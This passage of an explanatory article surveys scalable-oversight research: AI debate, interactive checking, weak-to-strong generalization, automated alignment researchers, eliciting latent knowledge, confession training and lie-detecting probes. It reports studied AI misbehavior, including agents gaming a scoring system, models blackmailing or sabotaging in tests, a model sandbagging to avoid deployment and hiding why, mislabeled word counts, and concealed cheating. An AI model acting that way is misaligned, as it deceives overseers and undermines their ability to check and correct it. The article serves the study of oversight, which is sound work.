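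*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without any help. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This is what the bet predicts, since accuracy would have fallen if persuasiveness helped liars more.

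These effects are large, but hidden information probably accounts for much of them. The judge hadn't read the story, and a debater could supply a missing fact in one sentence. The judge could also trust that quotations came from the story, because software checked them. The honest debater often had a decisive passage to quote, and the dishonest debater couldn't make one up.

A judge may also have every relevant fact and still be unable to follow a physics argument, in which case a debater can't settle the matter with a quotation. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this by adding questions about mathematics, programming, logic and images, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat answering unaided when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the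 debaters.

So the evidence supports debate more for the tenant's question about her lease than for the one about the particle accelerator. In most requests, the person lacks both some information and some expertise. A doctor reviewing an AI's diagnosis might have missed a line on page 40 of the patient's records, which a debate would bring to her attention, or she might not know enough about a rare disease to see why that line matters.

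### One adviser or two

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. Consultancy is closer than debate to how people use AI, but judges were less accurate with it across the studies by Michael, Khan and Kenton. Zhang and colleagues note that the consultant in this comparison argues for the wrong answer half the time, which is far from normal use.

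A judge's overall accuracy depends a lot on that choice. If a share *s* of the advice is right, and she accepts a share *a* of right advice and *f* of wrong advice, then on a question with two answers

accuracy = *sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*).

Suppose she accepts 90% of right advice and 42% of wrong advice. When half the advice is right, her accuracy is 74%, the same as in Michael and colleagues' experiment. When 90% is right, it rises to 87%, above the 84% for debate. A company could conclude that debate isn't worth the trouble.

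But she still accepts 42% of the wrong advice. If she is right in 84% of debates whichever answer the first AI gave, a debate would cut that to 16%. For a supervisor worried about mistakes she can't see, accepting less wrong advice may be worth a small loss of overall accuracy. With these numbers, debate gives higher overall accuracy whenever less than about 81% of the advice is right, so she might not lose any accuracy on harder requests.

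Michael and colleagues also found that about half of judges' errors with a single adviser happened because the adviser withheld relevant evidence. In debates, nearly half of the errors were due to mistakes by the honest debater. A more capable AI should make fewer mistakes when it argues honestly and be better at hiding evidence when it doesn't, so the advantage of debate should grow. When Kenton and colleagues let the AIs choose which answer to defend, judges still accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than with a single adviser.

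### Newer experiments and training

Later work tested debate on questions where judges already had opinions. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. The largest gain, about 15 points, was among people with mainstream views judging claims about COVID-19. The gain was smaller, about 5 points, among skeptics who had started with the wrong verdict.

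Carro and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used subjective questions and first measured which side each model favored. Models argued more persuasively for the side they favored, as the case for debate would predict. But when they could choose a side, they tended to pick the one they expected the judge to like. The second speaker also had a significant advantage. A supervisor should therefore run each debate again with the order reversed and be suspicious of the result if the winner changes.

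These experiments all test whether debate helps someone reach a verdict. The original proposal was to train on those verdicts, which is a harder test because the debaters then learn the judge's weaknesses. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model to win reading-comprehension debates against itself. An AI judge became about four percentage points more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. The debate result is the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found when they trained a model for approval without an opponent. It is encouraging, but the gain was small and the judge again couldn't see the text.

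A related method trains a model to write answers that a weaker model can check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) alternately rewarded the model for convincing the checker with correct solutions and with wrong ones, while the checker learned to tell them apart. According to Zhang and colleagues, this training also made the solutions easier for people with limited time to check.

Irving gives a reason to worry that an AI may learn to trick its human judge as training continues. A Go program trained only against a weak opponent of fixed strength learns moves that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A human judge's ability is also roughly fixed. In a debate, the opposing AI improves along with the debater and can expose its tricks, but only those the judge can recognize once they are explained.

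Current AIs also don't debate very well. Irving told 80,000 Hours that their accuracy decays after a couple of turns, whereas people can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points. Short debates may therefore be weak evidence of how long debates between more capable AIs would go. Short debates also leave little room for obfuscated arguments, which need many steps.

### Questioning a single AI

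A user who has only one AI can question it herself. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited resources. In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that makes no mistakes, but they allow for a human verifier who does and for an honest AI that sometimes gives inadequate answers.

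The user picks something to check, the AI supplies the details, and she carries out the check. She rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. She accepts it once the passed checks add up to enough evidence, by a standard she has set in advance, and rejects it if she runs out of time first. The paper proves a bound on each kind of error:

- If the claim is false, the chance that she ever accepts it is at most a level she has chosen, whatever the AI says.
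- If the claim is true and there is time for enough checks, the chance that she accepts it is at least the product, over all the rounds, of the chances that the AI answers adequately and she checks correctly.

Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. The user can check the claim with a quick randomized test that a wrong product passes at most half the time. If the user makes a mistake in 2% of tests and an honest AI responds adequately 99% of the time, a false claim passes each test at most 52% of the time, and a true one passes at least 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%, of the time.

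| Tests required | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 14% | 91% |
| 5 | 4% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 20 | Under 0.001% | 55% |

Extra tests protect the judge against false claims but give a true claim more chances to fail. They may also tire her, which would make her more likely both to accept false claims and to reject true ones. Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which several small checks keep both kinds of error within their targets, but one big check with the same total effort doesn't.

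The method depends on the user knowing how likely each check is to expose a false claim. In one of the paper's examples, a conference organizer checks a schedule by picking requirements at random. If there are 50 requirements and the schedule violates one, each check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the violation. She would need 149 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so she would do better to go through all 50 requirements. An obfuscated argument presents the same difficulty, but it may be too long to check in full. An opposing AI in a debate could point her to the flaw, but only if it knew where the flaw was.

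For a business strategy or a piece of personal advice, nobody can say how likely a given question is to expose a bad answer. The theory also covers only claims that are definitely true or false. The paper's simulations involved no people. One model questioned another about difficult academic problems and rejected most of the wrong answers that the other was told to defend. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models but not for others.

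### Systems far beyond human ability

In August 2026, Irving discussed these methods for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, at the ILIAD III conference. They began by stating beliefs they thought the other might reject, and the listener raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky's opening claim that aligning superhuman AI is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signaled strong disagreement.

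Yudkowsky objected to methods like debate in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, arguing that setting AIs against each other stops working once they are advanced enough to coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. They have nothing to gain from coordinating within a single debate, since one side's win is the other's loss. They might still coordinate if both cared about something outside the debate, such as getting people to approve a plan that would give AIs more power. Supervision is meant to find out whether they would care about such things.

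Other critics think a sufficiently capable AI whose goal is to win would look for ways other than arguing, such as manipulating the judge. A supervisor could limit the debaters to short text and block their access to other systems, but text may be enough to manipulate someone. AIs too weak to do any of this are safer to use as debaters, but they may also be too weak to help with questions far beyond human ability.

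In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving said that nobody can currently prove, even in a simplified mathematical model, that the existing methods would keep working as AIs become superhuman. He expects a sharp change once people can no longer understand what the AIs are doing, and he thinks companies' evidence comes almost entirely from before that point. He would like AI development to slow down now.

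Irving's limited optimism comes from the number of methods that nobody has tried. Debate can follow many different rules, and theory can show which ones fail before anyone builds a superhuman AI to test them on. For example, Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments are easy to describe mathematically, and prover-estimator debate was a direct response to them. Computers can also check proofs, so Irving expects AIs to speed up this kind of research more than most. He thinks an AI that starts out close enough to good behavior might help supervise its successors well, so that each generation also behaves well.

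That hope requires the first AIs in the chain to be honest enough to help, and researchers to find a workable method before they need it. Yudkowsky's claim about institutions applies to the timing as much as to the mathematics, because a method on paper doesn't help a company that won't wait or pay for it. Irving himself expects that methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and that companies racing each other would struggle to adopt them.

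Christiano, who helped invent debate and then helped find its main weakness, is also cautious. According to the podcaster Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thought in November that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. After that, he hopes AIs will work out a solution themselves, which people would then have to judge.

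## Training on tasks people can judge and relying on generalization

Specifications, critics and debates are ways to judge hard answers reliably. A developer can instead train the model only on requests whose answers people can judge, and rely on it to behave the same way on the others. People often rely on each other in this way. A driving examiner, for example, watches someone drive around one town for less than an hour and then licenses her to drive anywhere in the country.

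Being correct and winning approval earn the same rewards when evaluators make no mistakes. The developer could detect a model that had learned to seek approval only on requests that evaluators get wrong, and those have deliberately been left out of training. Whether intent alignment carries over to such requests therefore depends on which goal models tend to learn, and the developer can't determine that from the training data.

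### From easy examples to hard ones

In the simplest version, easy-to-hard generalization, the developer trains a model on easy examples with reliable labels and then uses it on hard ones. Researchers test whether this works on hard examples whose correct answers they know but withhold from training.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried an extreme case in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used easy examples, statements about which of two numbers is larger, to find a pattern in a model's internal activity that separated true statements from false ones. They then used that pattern to score much harder material, such as sequences of computer commands that might be malicious.

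With the larger of two Llama models, the pattern from number comparisons ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the smaller model, the figure was only 67%. Methods that learned from unlabeled commands reached at most 75% when at least 99% of those commands were safe, as they would be in most real collections.

The approach did badly when the hard examples had a feature that stood out more than truth did. On math problems, mentioning that some character agreed with one of the two solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by over ten percentage points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five. Canavan and colleagues also asked which statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, and a supervisor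 without ground truth would have had no sign of this from the labels.

The methods also produced about as high confidence on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on math. Combining several methods helped somewhat but not reliably. These experiments extracted judgments from existing models, mostly without retraining them, so they don't show how a model would behave after full training on easy tasks.

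### A weak model teaching a strong one

Often there are no easy examples close enough to the task, and the only available labels contain mistakes. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A small model plays the part of human evaluators, and a larger one plays the part of an AI that knows more than they do:

1. Train the weak model on some examples with ground truth.
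2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train the strong model on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the strong model on the ground truth, to see how well it could have done.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (result − weak supervisor) / (fully supervised strong model − weak supervisor).

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the fully supervised strong model 80%, and the strong model trained on weak labels 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model trained on weak labels is only as accurate as its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it is less accurate.

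A strong model can outperform its supervisor because some of the supervisor's mistakes are hard to learn. If the mistakes are random, no rule predicts them, and the rule that best fits the labels on new examples is the true one. But if the supervisor always gets a certain kind of question wrong, the strong model can learn to make the same mistake, and will fit the labels better if it does.

Burns and colleagues found that strong models consistently did better than the weak models that supervised them. When training also rewarded the strong model for sticking to its own confident predictions, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Results were much poorer on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model has to do.

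Even a PGR of 1 would leave one answer in five wrong in the example above. If the two models' accuracies are close, say 78% and 80%, a one-point measurement error changes the PGR by 0.5. Step 4 requires ground truth, so nobody can calculate a PGR for the hard-to-judge requests that motivate the research.

### Letting the model label its own data

A developer who distrusts the available labels can try doing without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model look for labels that fit together. They assumed that a model that has read a great deal of human writing already has concepts such as "correct" and "helpful", so that training only has to bring them out. Their method works roughly as follows:

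1. Take a few thousand claims without labels, and mark eight of them true or false at random.
2. Pick another claim, and have the model predict its label from the labels so far.
3. Fix any contradictions. For example, two different answers to the same math problem can't both be right.
4. Keep the new label if it improves the score below. If it doesn't, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
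5. Repeat many times, going back over earlier labels, and then train the model on the result.

The score is

α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts and the first part is a sum of log probabilities. Consider four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Ruling out contradictions leaves four ways to label them. Approving of honesty and of cheating is one, but each of those labels makes the other harder to predict. Approving of honesty and correct code scores best.

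The table shows how accurate Llama models became with these labels and with the ground truth.

| Task | With ground truth | With the model's own labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this solution to a school math problem right? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |

People got only 60% on the blog posts, so the model's own labels were much better than theirs would have been. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers, the model reached 68.0% with its own labels and 65.5% with labels from human raters. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 this way. The resulting assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding. (Another reward model did the scoring,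 so this comparison is about approval, not ground truth.)

The method can't find a concept that the model wouldn't come up with on its own. The researchers tested this by pretending to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun and telling the model only to pick the better poem. It did no better than guessing. A user's intent is often a preference of this kind, which a model can't work out from internal consistency alone. For example, checking that the totals match won't reveal that the charity's treasurer also wants to know where her $4,000 went. So the researchers expect people to go on writing the principles an AI should follow and checking that it interprets them as intended.

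*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when such methods should work. It treats this method, debate and some others as searches for the set of behaviors to which a pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. The search succeeds if the model's probabilities are a good approximation of the process that generated the data. If they aren't, consistency won't help. For example, the aether would be consistent with everything else in a model trained only on the physics of 1880, even though it doesn't exist.

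### AI agents looking for better methods

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an attempt to automate research on weak-to-strong supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a strong model with four billion parameters and a weak one with half a billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23.

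They then set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on the problem. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague research direction. The agents shared findings on a forum and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. When they had no assigned directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

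One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example and combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's prediction. Suppose the supervisor prefers response A and is right 60% of the time on such examples, but the strong model rates B as four times as likely to be the better response. If the two judgments are independent, the odds in favor of B are 4 × (0.4/0.6), or about 2.7 to 1, so the method changes the label to B. It then trains the strong model on the revised labels, uses the trained model to revise them again, and retrains. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, gives more weight to examples where the supervisor's label agrees with a pattern that represents truth in the strong model and was found without labels. In both methods, much of the knowledge comes from the strong model, and the supervisor mainly helps to indicate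 which question to answer.

The gains only partly carried over to new tasks. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging math solutions and 0.47 on judging code. The code score was still twice the human researchers' result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were weaker for code.

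The researchers also tried one method on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved results by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they elicited the model's opinions too crudely. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the best method may still be untested at that scale.

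The 0.97 figure is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could check their scores as often as they liked. Some trained many copies of a model with different random starting points and kept the one with the highest score. If 100 equally good models each have a random measurement error of about one percentage point, the best will look about 2.5 points better than it is. With a gap of 20 points between the weak and strong models, that adds 0.125 to the PGR. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which worked, so they needed neither the weak model nor the strong one.

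None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, and the results on math and code are still better evidence than the 0.97, since the agents developed the methods on a different task. But research on requests that nobody can judge has neither a score for agents to improve nor an answer key that researchers can use to catch such tricks, and this experiment had both.

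In Anthropic's August follow-up, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), agents had a different task. Claude trained models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and privacy violations, and found a fix for all ten without making the models less capable. Anthropic reports that the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and held up in a separate audit over longer conversations. This is more encouraging about scale, but people already knew how to measure all ten failures.

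### Copied mistakes and borrowed knowledge

Burns and colleagues themselves pointed out two ways in which experiments with small supervisors may be too optimistic about human ones.

First, a future AI may find human mistakes easier to copy. A model with half a billion parameters makes odd mistakes that a larger model may have no ready way to represent. People's mistakes are all over the text that models learn from, and a capable model can predict them very well. If the strong model in the earlier example copied its supervisor on a share *t* of questions, chosen at random, and used its own knowledge on the rest, its accuracy would be

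60% × *t* + 80% × (1 − *t*),

which makes the PGR exactly 1 − *t*. A model that learned to predict its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

PGR alone doesn't show how much a strong model copies its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor gets 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and two strong models each get 25 wrong. Both models have a PGR of 0.75. The first model's mistakes are all among the supervisor's 40. The second model's mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's, so about 10 fall among those 40 and 15 among the other 60. The supervisor could catch those 15, but she would approve every mistake the first model made. Researchers should therefore also report the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the strong model repeats, which is 63% for the first model and 25% for the second.

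Second, the strong model may have learned the answers from human writing. Researchers test these methods on questions whose answers somebody knows, and people have usually written about those answers. For example, many websites correct the common misconceptions in the table above. A little weak supervision may be enough to bring out this kind of knowledge, but it could be harder to bring out knowledge that an AI worked out for itself and that no human has put into words.

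The 2025 label-free study considered a narrower form of this problem, in which the test questions appear in the training text. Its researchers couldn't inspect Llama's training text, but they point out that the data for their Claude assistant was certainly not in Claude's. This addresses memorized questions but not the broader worry, because Claude's training text still included many human discussions of what makes an answer helpful. A better test would use facts that people established only after the model's training text ends. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects too recent to appear in that text.

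### Why a proxy is hard to validate

Bowkis and colleagues describe what a developer has to believe to rely on generalization. They distinguish the true task, which the AI is meant to perform, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is being honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

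There is reason to expect the skill to transfer, because both tasks involve predicting how models behave, and an AI that gets good at the proxy may have learned what makes models honest or dishonest. But training on the proxy can't correct flaws in the tests that define it. If those tests miss a kind of dishonesty, such as leaving a failed experiment out of a report, the AI could predict every result perfectly and still design experiments that miss it.

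To find out whether the skill transferred, the developer has to judge some of the experiments the AI designs, and she would have less need of a proxy if she could do that. If she can't, she doesn't know from a high proxy score how well the AI does on the true task. Trying several proxies doesn't solve this, because she can't tell which one transferred best.

The argument for training on a proxy task is strongest when nobody can judge the true task. When judging is possible but slow, a proxy can still save a lot of work. Suppose a panel needs 20 hours to evaluate one experimental design. Training directly on 10,000 designs would take 200,000 hours of evaluation, while checking 100 designs from an AI trained on the proxy would take 2,000. If all 100 were sound, the developer could be fairly confident that no more than about 3% of similar designs were bad, but she couldn't assume the same of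 designs more ambitious than the ones the panel checked.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to validate a proxy. One is to understand generalization well enough to predict when a skill will transfer, which would remove the need to check. Nobody can do this yet. The other is to get better at judging the true task, for example with critics or debate, and use that to check the proxy. Relying on generalization then takes less work than applying the other methods of supervision directly, but it is only as reliable as they are.

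Some people expect the problem to go away by itself as developers train models on a wider range of tasks that computers can check. They can point out that models already do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing, so developers have probably trained models on it with reliable feedback. Models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence that skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong.

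They also mention a separate risk that an AI will do well in training but worse in real use because the situations differ. They are less worried about this, since a developer can keep training the AI on examples from real use. That helps only if somebody can judge those examples.

### How far alignment training carries over

The studies so far mostly measured accuracy. Intent alignment depends on whether a model trained to behave well in some situations also behaves well in others. The best evidence on this comes from tests in which a model acts as an agent with a strong goal that it could reach by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4.

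| Extra training | Misbehavior on the tests |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI doesn't misbehave | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
| About three times as much of that data | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

Training on around 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in nearly the same situation removed only a third of the misbehavior, which is surprisingly little. Including the reasons for the good behavior helped much more than examples alone.

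The advice conversations are the most interesting case for relying on generalization. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. It also led to better results on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice was crucial, since misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why.

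Training on scenarios like the tests also had the drawback of improving test scores without reducing misbehavior on separate audits. This kind of training gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 its near-zero blackmail rate, but according to Kutasov and colleagues, the model still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The low blackmail rate therefore made Sonnet 4.5 look better aligned than it was, and Anthropic lost a useful warning sign.

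The researchers think the original problem came from a gap in safety training. Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models was nearly all ordinary chat, in which the AI had no tools. When the models were given tools in a dramatic story, they seem to have fallen back on what they had read about AIs, much of it science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

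OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found that a similar approach generalized much less. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing to behave well, a second copy on the same number about AIs choosing to behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in math, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the first copy did best and the second did worst. On most tests of chat behavior, the first two did about equally well. On tests in which the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

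The two companies' results may be compatible. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Its documents also described particular choices, while many of Anthropic's explained what kind of character Claude should have. Documents may have more effect when later training builds on them. Anthropic's approach may also depend on details that other developers would struggle to reproduce, as the effect of the rewriting step suggests.

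Even at Anthropic, the successes don't seem typical. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was describing the usual outcome, whereas Kutasov and colleagues reported the best of the many variants they had tried.

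In all of these tests, as in the audits on which Claude models improved during 2025, somebody could recognize the misbehavior. Whether good behavior carries over to answers that people can't judge depends on what the model has learned. If a model avoids blackmail because its training taught it to care about the people involved, that care should also make it reluctant to mislead a user who can't check its work. If it has only learned to avoid conduct that a judge would recognize as bad, it has no such reason to be honest with that user.

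A supervisor who relies on a developer's alignment results should ask how much the tests resemble the training data. When she trains or adjusts a model herself, she can hold back an entire type of request for testing, not just some examples of each type. For example, she can train the model to admit failures in spreadsheets and summaries, then test whether it also admits them in code, with a programmer who knows the answers judging the results.

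## Getting the model to report what it knows

An AI often has information about its own answer that the person judging it lacks. The agent that couldn't explain the treasurer's missing $4,000 and made up an explanation had all the evidence it needed to tell her it had done so. If it reliably admitted such things, she could learn that the answer was bad without judging it herself. Current models sometimes do this already, as Greenblatt's models often admitted their shortcuts when he asked. To make it dependable, a developer has to reward honest reports, but if nobody can tell which reports are honest, the developer is again rewarding output that people can't judge.

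Christiano described the difficulty in *Inaccessible Information* (2020). Developers can train a model to predict what Alice will say next by comparing its predictions with what she says. The model may predict well because it has worked out what she is thinking, but if it reports her thoughts, developers have nothing to check the report against. Christiano calls information inaccessible if nobody can check it directly and training the model on things people can check doesn't get the model to report it.

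### The diamond in the vault

The best-known version of the problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that runs a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if the AI took a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks best to them.

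Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce a video that looks as good as if the diamond were safe. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards. More cameras would help for a while, but the owner would then be in a contest with her own AI. She would rather ask it whether the diamond is still there.

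So the developer adds a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions using what the predictor has worked out. She trains it on cases people fully understand, such as a weak AI's obvious attempts at tampering. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out about the diamond in human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person who saw the video and the list of actions would believe.

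| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 training cases that people judged correctly | Matches all 1,000 labels | Matches all 1,000 labels |
| The same cases, if people got ten wrong | Matches 990 | Matches all 1,000 |
| 100 later thefts that people can't detect | Reports all 100 | Reports none |

The developer can't tell from the training scores which reporter she has, and any mistakes in her labels favor the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected this one because of a plausible counterexample, without claiming that training would usually produce the human simulator. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, their group, ARC, tried to separate the two situations by the model's internal reasons for predicting that the camera will show a diamond.

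Optimists reply, as they do about intent alignment in general, that the model has already learned honest behavior from human writing and training only has to bring it out. Training on raters' systematic mistakes would still discourage that honesty. A more practical reply is that a model that simulates the rater has to guess what the rater knows. If developers vary what raters know without informing the model, telling the truth may be easier than guessing.

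### Rewarding a model for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the most direct attempt to train for honest reports. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a second output, in which it

1. lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have satisfied;
2. assesses, with evidence, whether the answer satisfied each one;
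3. lists any uncertainties and judgment calls.

A separate reward model scores this confession for honesty alone, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the count was right. In its confession, it admitted that it had not kept to the counts.

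Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it misbehaved in half of them, it failed to confess to 8.8% of its misbehavior, but if it misbehaved in only a tenth, that share rises to 44%. The figure also leaves out false confessions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the model had behaved well, it mostly said so or didn't mention the misbehavior in question, even before confession training. Training mainly made it admit more of what it had done wrong.

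OpenAI also tried training against a weak judge that the model could fool. As expected, the model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak and colleagues think honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. A model that cheated can show how it did so, and a specific admission, like a flaw that a critic points out, is fairly easy to check. The judge needs no ground truth, so developers can train confessions alongside all of a model's ordinary tasks.

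This argument is much weaker for denials. If the model reports no problems, checking the report is as hard as checking the answer. Suppose the judge has a 1% chance of noticing a subtle trick that the model leaves out, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest account of the trick and penalizing the model for it. If the penalties are equal, the model does better by leaving the trick out, and the developer would have to penalize omissions more than five times as heavily to make honesty the better choice. She could also plant opportunities to cheat and reward the model for reporting them. But she would have to hope that its honesty carries over to tricks she doesn't know about, and that it can't distinguish the planted opportunities from the others.

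When OpenAI examined failures to confess, it found that most were due to confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A more worrying result came from one of Barak and colleagues' tests, in which the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50% and so had a reason to do badly on purpose. Confession training seemed to make its reports on this test worse. In most of the inadequate reports, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but left out what matters most for intent alignment, that it had done so to stay below the limit.

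A model may also describe a shortcut without treating it as a problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In the 681 runs where agents clearly exploited one, they presented it as a successful strategy 43% of the time and questioned its validity in only about 17% of runs. A supervisor may therefore learn more by asking "How did you get this result?" than "Did you cheat?"

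Other researchers have changed how they train the reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps the reporter in a separate set of weights that developers switch off while the main model answers, so training it can't make ordinary answers worse. The paper also describes earlier work in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions then became more willing to admit hidden goals. In simulations for *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), penalties for cheating could leave concealed cheating in place. In one set-up, the cheating was still fully concealed in five of ten runs after 8,000 training updates. Rewarding reports from the start prevented this in all six runs where it was used.

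False confessions are a problem too. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that confession rates varied greatly with the hidden behavior and the wording of the question. A control model with no implanted behavior produced a specific, sinister-sounding confession, and its details came mostly from the question.

### Lie detectors that read activations

A developer can also look inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. In its simplest form,

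score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,

where the *h*'s are the activations and the developer fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that lies score higher than honest statements. She then sets a threshold that few harmless answers exceed.

A probe from Apollo Research reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging only 1% of harmless answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, and after correction the probe caught 73.2%. If 200 of 10,000 answers were lies, a probe with that detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would catch 146 lies and raise 98 false alarms, so about 40% of its warnings would be wrong.

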